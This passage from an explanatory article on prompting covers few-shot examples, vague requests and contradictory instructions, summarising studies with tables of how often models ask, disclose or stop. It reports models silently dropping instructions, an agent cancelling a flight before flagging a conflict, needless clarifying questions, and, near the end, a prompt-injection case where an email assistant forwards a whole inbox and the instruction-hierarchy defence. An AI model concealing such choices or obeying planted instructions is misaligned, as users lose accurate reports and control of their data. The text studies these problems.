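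DeepSeek's word "consistently" therefore looks too strong as a general rule for reasoning models, but its advice is still a sensible starting point. A capable model can often do a task from a good description alone, and an example then adds little and may introduce a pattern the writer didn't intend. The advice dates from January 2025 and concerns one model, so Anthropic's warning about techniques tied to a named model applies. A developer using a different model should try the prompt both with and without examples.

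Examples are most likely to help when a description leaves the boundaries of a category unclear. In Çelebi and Penczynski's tests, examples helped GPT 5.4 far more with promises than with strategic thinking, where the codebook already spelled out each level. People disagree about whether "I'll probably choose B" counts as a promise, and a labelled example settles that more easily than a definition.

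### Checking a set of examples

Before running a prompt, its writer can look for unintended rules by listing every simple rule that fits all the examples, including rules about position, length, order and which answer appears most often. If one of these rules would give different answers from the intended rule on likely inputs, the prompt needs another example that fits the intended rule but not the other.

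For the number lists, [7,10]→10 would be a good addition to the clear pair. Neither number is a power of two, so that rule no longer works. The new example also rules out two patterns that are easy to miss. In the clear pair, the selected number comes first and then second, so a model might expect it to come first again. The selected numbers are 2 and 4, so a model might continue the series with 6.

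The same method works for prose. The council employee's bus-route summary ended by advising the councillor to vote in favour. It therefore fits at least three rules:

- Match the length and tone, and advise a vote in favour.
- Match the length and tone, and pass on whatever the report recommends.
- Match the length and tone, and give advice only if the councillor has asked for it.

Which example to add depends on which rule the employee wants. A summary stating that a report recommended rejecting a scheme would exclude the first rule, and one that gives no advice, because the councillor hadn't asked for any, would exclude the first two. If the employee has no suitable summary, it is quicker to add a sentence: "Copy the length and tone of this summary, but don't advise her how to vote."

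It then helps to try the prompt on a case where the rules give different answers. A flood-wall report that recommends building the wall is a poor test, because a model that always advises a vote in favour and one that passes on the report's recommendation would both advise voting for it. If the report recommended against a scheme, only the first model would advise a vote in favour.

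## Vague requests that models answer without asking

A vague request omits information needed to determine a single correct response, so the model has to pick one, just as it has to pick a rule when its examples fit several. Unlike a contradictory request, a vague one can always be satisfied, but its writer would often reject some of the responses that satisfy it.

### What a request can leave open

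*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates ambiguity from missing information. It is a set of tests for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. An ambiguous request has several valid readings, each with its own complete answer. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films had different actresses. A request with missing information has one sensible reading but lacks a detail that the model needs. "Book a reasonable flight," for example, gives no budget.

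Other requests are left open on purpose. Someone who asks for a poem may be happy with any subject, so asking them to choose one would only delay the poem.

"Summarise the attached report for Councillor Osei" could belong to any of these groups. The request is open if she would be happy with any competent summary, missing information if she needs the cost of the flood wall before Thursday's vote, and ambiguous if the office uses "summary" for both a general abstract and a voting brief. Which group it belongs to depends on what people in the office need and mean, and the model has no access to that.

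Open requests call for varied replies rather than clarifying questions, and models can get this wrong too. *Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) paired narrow requests with wider ones, such as "Write an email to Dan" with "Write an email", and used several measures of variety to test whether five small models gave more varied replies to the wider request. Even with the best measure for each model, the wider request scored higher in only 60% to 75% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Some of the errors may come from the measures rather than the models.

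### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models ask about ambiguity they can recognise. They drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions labelled as ambiguous or clear. Of these, 575 were ambiguous and 425 clear. AmbigQA also includes several specific rewrites of each ambiguous question, for a total of 2,460 rewrites in this sample.

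Ten models responded to the questions, and another model, GPT-5-nano, checked each reply for an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In a separate test, Su and Cardie defined ambiguity in the prompt and told the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous. They ran both tests with and without relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The table shows the results without passages.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions when answering |
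|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% |

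Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. GPT-4.1's disclosure gap was 75 percentage points. Adding passages to the prompt did not make any model ask more often, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4%.

Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect ambiguity in a question without showing it. That conclusion is weaker because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B applied the label to 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones, so its answers barely distinguished the two. GPT-4.1 separated them better, with a difference of 24 percentage points, but it still called 52% of the specific rewrites ambiguous. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it defined a question as ambiguous if it "could refer to different entities, time periods,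 or contexts", which is true of many short questions. Some of these apparent errors may also be correct, since people who label questions can overlook a reading.

The results with passages support Su and Cardie's claim better, although Su and Cardie saw little benefit from passages in the judging test. For nine of the ten models, passages widened the gap between how often the model labeled ambiguous questions as ambiguous and how often it gave clear questions that label. Claude 3.5 Haiku's gap grew from 7 to 25 percentage points. Most models therefore became better at telling the two kinds of question apart but still didn't ask for clarification more often.

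Although the models rarely asked, they may still have disclosed some of their assumptions. A reply that begins "In the 1999 film" shows the user which Annie the model chose, but the checker had no category for such replies. Su and Cardie also say the models were asked to answer "directly", which would discourage clarifying questions if the prompt used that word.

If a model says a question is ambiguous when asked, that doesn't prove it noticed the ambiguity while answering. The same limit applies to the answers to Mehta's follow-up question about hints. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *AMBISTEER*, using questions about images, such as "What is the man holding?" for a picture with several men. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state before it began answering, whether the question was ambiguous. The classifier was right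 77% of the time on one dataset and 94% on another, where guessing would give 50%. On the first dataset, the models almost never asked for clarification unless the prompt told them to.

This suggests that information about ambiguity is present when the model starts to answer, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. A language model wrote the first dataset's ambiguous questions by rewriting clear ones to be ambiguous, so the classifier may partly have detected that style of writing.

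### Whether newer models ask

None of the ten models Su and Cardie name is a reasoning model, although an extra table lists Claude 4.5 versions in place of the 3.5 ones. Results for models from late 2025 come mainly from agents, for which guessing is riskier because one wrong assumption can spoil many later steps.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with information removed, along with a tool for asking the user questions. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2 was on average 43% of the way through its actions and Claude was 50% of the way through.

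GPT-5.2's 52% and GPT-4.1's 0.3% come from tests too different to compare. One test used office work and gave the model a tool for asking questions, which itself hints that questions are welcome, while the other used trivia. The target for the office tasks is not 100%, because they came from Pu and colleagues' collection, which includes some that agents can complete by inferring the missing detail. Gemini 3 Flash's score of zero is harder to explain this way. Models from the same period now seem to differ so much that a general statement about whether models ask would mislead.

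### What vagueness does to performance

Kim (2025), in *DETAIL Matters*, had GPT-4 write 30 reasoning tasks and then rewrite each at two lower levels of detail. With plain prompts, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 60% on the vague versions to 83% on the detailed ones, and o3-mini's rose from 34% to 68%. The gain depended on the type of task:

| Type of task | Vague | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 45% | 92% |
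| Logic puzzles | 50% | 86% |
| Understanding code | 48% | 77% |
| Common sense | 71% | 79% |
| Decisions | 52% | 54% |

These figures probably overstate how much vagueness hides a model's ability. The rewriting instruction was to keep the core question but "remove guidance and constraints", and removing a constraint can change the answer. If the problem about sharing chairs among four rooms no longer says how many chairs the staff removed, nobody can work out that each room gets 71. There were only six tasks of each type, Kim didn't check them by hand, and a GPT model marked the answers. Kim also describes o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, as a variant of the older GPT-3.5-turbo, so it is unclear which model produced the lower scores.

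Shortening a request can change the task without making it vague, as when "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users". To filter out such changes, Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for cases in which every attempt reached the same result and that result satisfied the shortened request. They discarded those cases.

They then measured success with and without a tool for asking a simulated user, who knew the missing details. An agent succeeded if at least one of three attempts did. These are the results on MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents use software tools:

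| Model | Full request | One detail removed | One removed, can ask | Two removed | Two removed, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

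The three scores are 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that these three models had completed at least once. They also filled half of the set with vague versions that agents had always failed in trials. The fall from the first column therefore doesn't measure how often an ordinary vague request leads to failure. The improvement from asking is more informative, because it shows that these models could do much of the work and lacked only the information.

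Four of the five models performed worse with two details missing than with one, but when they could ask the user questions, they performed better with two missing. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user had more to tell them. A larger gap may also be easier to notice. Another of their results is consistent with this. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be particularly harmful because agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap more obvious.

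Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the descriptions of 500 software problems until an agent would be unlikely to solve them. Agents were given the full description, the short one alone, or the short one with an instruction that they must ask a simulated user questions. When required to ask, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the shortened problems and Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8%. These rates were as much as 80% of their rates with the full description. Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its full-description rate, and its questions were often too general to be useful. Across the models, asking raised success by up to 74% over the short description alone.

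The paper's success rates for Claude Sonnet 4, which recovered 89%, are inconsistent. The rate is 41.8% in the text, but a breakdown by the kind of information the agent requested implies about 62%.

### Gaps that models fill correctly

Models often guess correctly what a prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the standing instructions that developers write for applications. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task. A prompt for a travel adviser might specify a friendly tone, for example, but not mention visas. They then checked the output against all 20.

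In 41% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements (71%) and fell to 23% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather. Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6%.

A model may also guess an unstated requirement correctly in one version and miss it in another. When a developer switched versions of the same model, its success rate was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% on unstated requirements as on stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. A developer who had tested the old version might wrongly conclude that the new one couldn't produce such text.

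Stating every requirement creates a different problem, because models miss more of them when a prompt contains many. On average, models met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt stated them one at a time. When it stated 19 together, GPT-4o met 85% and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. A few of the requirements conflicted, but performance also dropped on many that did not. Yang and colleagues searched for a subset worth stating, which improved Llama's performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. It makes sense to state unusual or conditional requirements and leave out those that tests show the model meets without being told.

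### Telling a model to ask

A prompt can tell the model to ask for missing details instead of including them all. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested three such instructions on software problems, some described in full and some shortened. The mildest told agents to ask if anything was unclear. The next told them to check carefully for missing information before starting. The strongest said that success depended on having all the relevant details. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of full descriptions for which the agent asked a needless question, and the second is the share of shortened ones for which it failed to ask.

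| Model | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 10% / 42% | 3% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 24% / 9% | 36% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 2% / 90% | 6% / 66% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% / 31% | 8% / 83% | 4% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 95% / 9% | 93% / 6% |

The strong instruction worked well for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama asked about almost everything, Qwen never asked, and DeepSeek asked less when encouraged more strongly. The figures cover only the first three turns, so they exclude any questions an agent asked later, after exploring the code. The shortened descriptions also left out far more information than most real ones do, which should have made the gaps easier to spot.

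Riedler and colleagues found that prompting had similar side effects with image questions. An instruction to ask when unsure made Qwen3-VL ask for clarification on 44% of ambiguous questions and, judging by its overall score, about 18% of clear ones. When the researchers combined instructions to ask or to list readings with a direct adjustment of the models' internal state, the three models they tested asked or listed readings on 86% of ambiguous questions and 66% of clear ones. Using the ambiguity classifier to decide when to encourage this behaviour lowered the rates to 74% and 17%.

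Listing the possible readings of a vague request avoids the delay of asking the user to clarify, but the model then has to answer each reading correctly. In a human check of some replies that correctly listed several possibilities, between a quarter and a third contained factual errors about the image.

Warning a model that the evidence allows several answers can make its answers vary more. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed models a few points from an unknown curve and had them predict other points. Telling the models that the data did not identify a unique curve made their predictions vary more across repeated runs, especially where the data constrained the curve least. An unrelated warning had little effect. The relevant warning was much less effective when the model predicted all the points in one reply, because each prediction then influenced the next.

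The added variation helps a researcher who runs the prompt 50 times. Someone who runs it once gets a single prediction and can't see that other runs would have differed, unless the prompt also tells the model to give a range.

Training could address the problem more directly. Su and Cardie suggest that models rarely ask because training has rewarded complete answers. They propose rewarding clarification but did not test this. Riedler and colleagues describe two earlier projects that trained models on ambiguous image questions, one to ask for clarification and the other to match its response to the degree of ambiguity. Matching the response to the ambiguity is better for general use, because rewarding every question would probably produce a model that behaves like Llama in the table.

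Seeking clarification can also make agents more vulnerable to instructions planted by an attacker, as Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) report in *ASPI*.

### When a question is worth its cost

Pu and colleagues list three costs of a question: it interrupts the user, holds up the work and, if repeated too often, wears away trust. A model should ask when the expected cost of guessing is higher:

probability that the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of a question

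Suppose answering a clarifying question takes the user two minutes and correcting a wrong guess takes 20. Asking then saves time on average if the guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

The model also has to tell which requests are vague. Suppose it receives 100 requests, half of all guesses on vague ones are wrong, and a question always supplies the missing detail. Answering a vague request without asking then wastes ten minutes on average. The table combines these invented times with Vijayvargiya and colleagues' error rates.

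| How the model behaves | Total cost if 30 of 100 requests are vague | Total cost if 5 of 100 are vague |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 300 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Always asks | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, mild instruction | 254 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate instruction | 115 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, strong instruction | 134 minutes | 82 minutes |
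| Claude Sonnet 4, strong instruction | 107 minutes | 23 minutes |

With 30 vague requests, the moderate instruction saves Claude Sonnet 3.5's user more than two hours compared with the mild one. With only five, the mild instruction is better because the moderate one leads to about 23 needless questions. Claude Sonnet 4 does best in both columns because it makes few mistakes of either kind. So a company that wants to encourage questions should first estimate how many of its users' requests are vague.

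The model can also answer and state its main assumption. If the assumption takes 12 seconds to read and lets the user correct a wrong guess in five minutes instead of 20, stating one for every request takes up 95 minutes of the user's time when 30 requests are vague and about 33 minutes when five are. Only Claude Sonnet 4 does better, and only when vague requests are rare.

This approach works for the flood-wall summary because the employee has time to ask for another version before Thursday. An agent with permission to send the summary should ask before sending it, because otherwise the employee would learn of the agent's assumption only after the summary had gone out.

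## Contradictory instructions that models settle silently

When a prompt contains conflicting instructions, any response the model writes will break at least one of them, and the person who wrote the prompt may never learn which.

### Contradiction and tension

"Write exactly five sentences" and "write at least ten sentences" contradict each other because no text can do both. "Be brief" and "be complete" are only in tension, since a good writer can satisfy both well enough by leaving out what the reader doesn't need. In that case, the model may have nothing to disclose.

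Some instructions conflict only because of facts outside them. The council employee asked for a summary of at most 200 words that reproduced all 31 recommendations word for word. If each recommendation were six words long, the model could follow both instructions, because the recommendations would take up only 186 words. They actually fill three pages, so the model has to look at the report to detect the conflict.

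A model can follow one instruction, compromise, answer each separately, ask or refuse. Whether it also tells the user about the conflict is a further choice:

| What the model does | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Follows one instruction | A 200-word summary | The same summary, with a note that the recommendations did not fit |
| Compromises | 600 words that paraphrase the recommendations | The same text, with a note that it breaks both instructions |
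| Answers each separately | A 200-word summary, then all 31 recommendations | The same text, with a note that the whole exceeds the limit |
| Asks | "How long should this be?" | "The recommendations alone fill three pages. Should I drop them or the word limit?" |
| Refuses | "I can't help with this." | A refusal that names the two instructions |

The separate answers would probably suit the employee best, since they could delete whichever part they didn't need.

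### Conflicts that models recognise but don't mention

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, tested how models respond to strict contradictions. They wrote 100 simple requests for texts such as emails, stories and reviews. GPT-4o added requirements on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, then wrote further requirements that each contradicted an existing one. Two annotators corrected the results and a third reviewed them. They revised any conflict open to interpretation, such as a limit of 150–200 words alongside an instruction to be "brief". The researchers then made 864 single-conflict instructions, each with one contradictory requirement placed at the end.

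One instruction is to write an email asking a software developer for a product demo. The email must open with "I hope this message finds you well" and contain exactly five sentences, but requirements added at the end call for at least ten sentences and an opening apology or expression of regret. GPT-4o wrote an email without mentioning the contradictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed out both and asked which version the user wanted.

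In a separate test, the researchers asked models directly whether each instruction contained a conflict. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of real conflicts a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. F1 can make a model that reports too many conflicts look better than it is. Answering "yes" every time would score about 66% on this test, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 67.1%.

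The two middle columns below are calculated from the published F1 scores, which all use the same 100 conflict-free instructions. The last column covers instructions with one or two conflicts.

| Model | F1 | Recognised real conflicts | Reported conflicts where there were none | Mentioned conflicts unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% | 92% | 8% | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.3% | 99% | 26% | 45% |
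| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 86% | 9% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 85% | 13% | At most 2.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification in 36% of cases, and in another 9% it resolved the conflict itself and said so. GPT-4o answered without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases, so its disclosure gap was at least 82 percentage points.

These four models distinguish conflicting instructions from conflict-free ones much better than most models in Su and Cardie's test distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones, so the evidence that they can recognise the problem is stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 99% is less impressive because it also reported conflicts in about a quarter of the instructions labelled conflict-free, although the annotators may have missed a few real conflicts.

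Conflicts between different kinds of requirement were harder to recognise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only about 47 of the 100 conflicts between a keyword rule and a phrase rule, such as a ban on the word "unforgettable" and a required opening that contains it.

The Claude models mentioned conflicts more often when an instruction contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 18% of replies when the instruction had one conflict and 64% when it had five or six. Qwen2.5-32B got better at recognising conflicts as their number rose, but didn't mention them more often. When asked, it recognised conflicts in nearly every instruction that had more than two, but GPT-4o, which classified the replies, found no mention of a conflict in a sample of 100 replies. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found mentions in 11 of the same 100. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o 98% of the time and with Gemini 89.5%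 of the time, so the low rates are probably about right.

He et al. changed this behaviour by prompting models to check for contradictions first and ask for clarification if they found any. GPT-4o then asked for clarification on 96% of instructions with a single conflict, up from 1%. But it also asked for clarification on about 40% of conflict-free instructions, roughly three times its false-alarm rate when it only had to judge whether instructions conflicted. At these rates, if one request in 20 contained a conflict, only about 11% of its questions would be necessary.

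When models settled a conflict without asking, they tended to follow the later requirement. That is often a sensible guess, because people who add a requirement at the end of a request may have changed their minds.

### Opposed roles in one system prompt

A developer's standing instructions can conflict too. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave models a system prompt that assigned two opposed roles equal authority and did not say which should prevail. The eight pairs included buyer and seller, risk-taker and risk-avoider, conservative and progressive, and an analyst who reports every figure paired with an explainer who leaves figures out.

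Five small and mid-sized models answered 20 ordinary questions for each pair of roles, ten written to draw out each role. The researchers separately asked each model directly whether the two roles were compatible. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of these checks but declared one in only 22% of their replies to the ordinary questions.

The two percentages use different standards, however. A reply to the direct question counted towards the 72% if it described the roles as incompatible or in tension. A reply to an ordinary question counted towards the 22% only if it stated that the roles were in conflict or that no answer could satisfy both. Another 36% mentioned only some tension. Applying the looser standard to both gives 72% and 58%, which shrinks the gap from 50 points to 14.

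Many of these pairs are also closer to tension than to strict contradiction. A model acting as both a helpful and a cautious assistant can often give a useful answer with a sensible warning. The study reports no direct checks on compatible roles, such as a teacher and a gardener, so the models may tend to find tension whenever they are asked about it.

When models had to settle a conflict between two roles, one role dominated 45% of the replies, 30% offered a compromise, 23% answered from each role separately and 2% refused. Neither side had much of an advantage on average, but the balance varied widely between pairs. When the model was both buyer and seller, the buyer dominated 48% of replies and the seller 14%.

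A compromise can also favour one side. A language model rated each reply's position on a scale from −2 (fully on one side) to +2 (fully on the other). It placed 35% of the apparent compromises away from the midpoint, and a second judge placed 54% away from it, so the exact share is uncertain.

For the analyst and explainer roles, the researchers could check the lean without a judge by counting digits. Replies written only as the analyst contained 12 to 19 digits per 100 words, depending on the model, while replies written only as the explainer contained fewer than three. Many replies that were supposed to combine the roles contained far fewer digits than the analyst's. A patient who asked such an assistant about a treatment might get a clear, seemingly balanced answer and not know that the developer had also asked for effect sizes and margins of error.

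### Measuring the effect of framing

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the form of the reply depended on how the prompt introduced the two roles. One framing used the words "You are both" and named the roles. Another described each role on a separate line. The third merged the two descriptions and left out the names.

To compare the results, they used total variation distance, which measures how far apart two sets of percentages are:

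Total variation distance = ½ × the sum, over all categories, of the absolute difference between the two shares

Suppose two prompts produce these replies:

| | One side dominates | Compromise | Separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Prompt B | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The differences are 20, 0 and 20 points, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20 points, or a distance of 0.20. Halving the sum avoids counting a reply twice when it leaves one category and joins another. At least 20 of every 100 replies would have to change category to turn the first set of percentages into the second. Identical sets have a distance of 0, and sets with no category in common have a distance of 1.

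The average distance between the three framings was 0.283, meaning about 28 of every 100 replies would have to change category for one framing's results to match another's. The average distance between four versions of the "You are both" framing was 0.032, or about three in 100. Describing the roles on separate lines led to more separate answers, while merging the descriptions led to more replies in which one role dominated.

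The ratio of almost nine to one probably exaggerates the difference between the effects of framing and ordinary rewording. The four versions differed only in the phrase that joined the roles, such as "and you are also" or "as well as". Rewriting the long descriptions of the roles without changing their meaning might have changed more replies.

The framing changed the form of the replies much more than it changed which side they favoured. A developer who saw many one-sided answers might switch to describing each role on its own line and get replies that look more balanced but could still, on average, lean about as far towards the same side.

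### When a dropped requirement looks like inability

An evaluator who doesn't notice that two instructions conflict may conclude that a model can't follow one of them. Suppose a model passes a prompt only if it follows every instruction in it. If 20% of the prompts in a test contain a contradiction, no model can score above 80%.

The errors can also form a misleading pattern. If all 20 prompts say "exactly five sentences" first and "at least ten sentences" later, a model that always follows the later instruction will fail every five-sentence requirement. An evaluator might then conclude that the model can't write to a fixed length. If the instructions were reversed, the same model would write five sentences each time and might seem unable to write at length.

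Models also make mistakes with length. Even without conflicting instructions, the models that He and colleagues tested met length requirements less often than any other kind. To find out why a model missed one, the evaluator can remove the conflicting instruction and run the prompt several times. If the model then reliably writes five sentences, it was able to meet the requirement, and if it still fails, the conflict wasn't the only problem.

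*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) avoids the problem by checking for impossible combinations of instructions before testing. For example, one instruction asks for bullet points and forbids numbered lists, while another requires a numbered list to show items in a certain order. Both are ordinary formatting requests, and someone assembling a long prompt from such rules could easily include both without noticing the conflict.

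This kind of checking is much easier when the model's response mentions the conflict. The evaluator still has to mark one requirement as unmet, but can see that the prompt needs correcting before anyone draws conclusions about the model.

### Agents and models from 2026

Most of the models in those two studies are small or old by late 2026 standards. The best evidence on newer ones comes from tests of agents. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that were identical except that one contained a problem that should make the agent stop. In one of the eight categories, the problem was a contradiction in the instructions. On average, the models completed 90% of the clean tasks in that category but refused or asked for clarification on only 41% of the contradictory ones.

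The table covers only pairs in which the model completed the clean task, so a general inability to do the work can't explain the failures.

| Model | Stopped when the instructions conflicted |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.1% |
| GPT-4o | 15.5% |

The best newer models did far better than GPT-4o, but OpenAI's models did not improve steadily from one version to the next. Each category contained only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried each task once. A score near 43% therefore has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is too small to be meaningful.

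These scores measure whether an agent stopped, which is different from whether it disclosed the conflict. An agent would fail if it followed one instruction and clearly reported dropping the other, or if it did nothing and gave no reason. In 17.8% of the runs that called for stopping, across all eight categories, agents took no harmful action but did not clearly refuse or ask a question.

Disclosure can also come too late to be much help. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory, by which time the traveller had lost the seat.

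Two other studies of agents measured disclosure directly. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. When these models chose one of two conflicting instructions, they mentioned the conflict in 0.14% to 2.92% of replies. That range excludes replies in which the model asked a question instead of choosing, so it understates how often users would learn of a problem.

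*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studied conflicts between a user's saved preferences and the instructions for a particular task. Agents mentioned the conflict in 5.1% of 1,383 runs, stopped to ask in 5.9% and disclosed nothing in 89%. The few useful disclosures were simple. In one, the task required an error summary in JSON, a data format for software, but the user preferred plain language. The agent produced the JSON and added a plain-language explanation, with a note about the preference.

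Among 2026 models, the strongest agents often stop when instructions contradict each other, but some others usually carry on. None of these results covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why replies leave conflicts out

A model may fail to notice a conflict while answering, even if it can identify the same conflict when asked. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B a system prompt requiring replies only in English, then had a user ask for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. When asked in a separate prompt only whether the instructions conflicted, the model was almost always right.

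They also examined the written reasoning of three models on a larger set of conflicts about format and wording. As the instructions moved further apart, the reasoning of Gemma and Qwen3.6 more often left out or misstated the instruction that should have prevailed. A model can't report a conflict involving an instruction it no longer keeps track of. This is good evidence that models can miss conflicts in long conversations, but it explains less about short requests like the demo email request, where the conflicting sentences are close together.

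In other cases, a model notices the conflict but leaves it out of the reply. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gave models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification they wrote for the user. But the most common failure was showing no sign of noticing the conflict.

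*Hidden Commitment* (2026) gave models two documents that disagreed. The researchers could change which document a model answered from by adjusting its internal state, but they could only partly control whether it disclosed the disagreement. This suggests that choosing a side and reporting the choice depend on partly separate processes. Both of these studies concern conflicting facts, though, and models may handle conflicting instructions differently.

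The format of the task can also limit disclosure. In *Silent Arbitration*, the prompts required each model to reply in the first person as a single character, which discourages it from commenting on its instructions. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, 876 of the 1,383 runs consisted of a command to a software tool with no accompanying text, so the user had nothing to read. But format can't be the whole explanation, because agents disclosed the conflict or asked about it in only about 30% of the other 507 runs.

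GPT-4o is usually silent about conflicts, but it asked about them 96% of the time when instructed both to look for contradictions and to report them. Its silence therefore isn't fixed, but the result doesn't identify the cause, because the instruction combined looking with reporting. A useful comparison would be a prompt with an instruction to report any contradictions the model happens to find, but no instruction to look for them.

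Training that rewards complete answers is another plausible cause, and Su and Cardie suggested the same one for ambiguous questions. The evidence for it is indirect. When asked, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised almost the same share of conflicts, 85% and 86%. But when an instruction contained one conflict, GPT-4o mentioned it in 2% of replies and Claude in 18%. Ability to recognise conflicts can't account for that difference, though the companies' training methods might. None of these studies changed what a model's training rewarded. A direct test would train two copies of one model, reward only one for pointing out contradictions, and compare their replies to prompts that contain a conflict but don't mention it.

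## Saying which instruction takes priority

Someone whose instructions might conflict can include a priority rule, a statement of which instruction prevails. The council employee could write, "If the recommendations don't fit in 200 words, keep to the limit and say that you left them out." This rule gives the word limit priority and also requires the model to disclose the omission. Without that requirement, the model could follow the rule and still leave the reader unaware that anything is missing.

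A model can also get an order of priority from message roles or from training. Chat software marks each message as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and developers generally expect the system prompt to take priority over the user's messages. But the marker on a system message is only a few more tokens in the model's input until training gives it a meaning.

These sources of priority can conflict. A user might write, "My instructions take priority over everything above," but a model that always obeyed such written priority rules would let any user overrule the developer.

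### An order learned in training

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, described OpenAI's attempt to train a model to follow a fixed order of priority among instructions. They argued that models were easy to attack because they often gave the developer's system prompt no more weight than text from strangers. In one of their examples, a user asks an email assistant to read the latest message, which contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to another address, and the assistant obeys. Security researchers call this a prompt injection.

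The instruction hierarchy puts system messages above user messages, and user messages above text from tools, such as web pages. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher ones. A chatbot told to sell cars should answer in Spanish if the user asks, but ignore a request to become a gardening helper.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and incompatible instructions. For the compatible examples, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and placed the pieces at different priority levels. The model learned to write the poem it would have written for the whole request. For the incompatible examples, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority instruction, or to refuse if it could not proceed.

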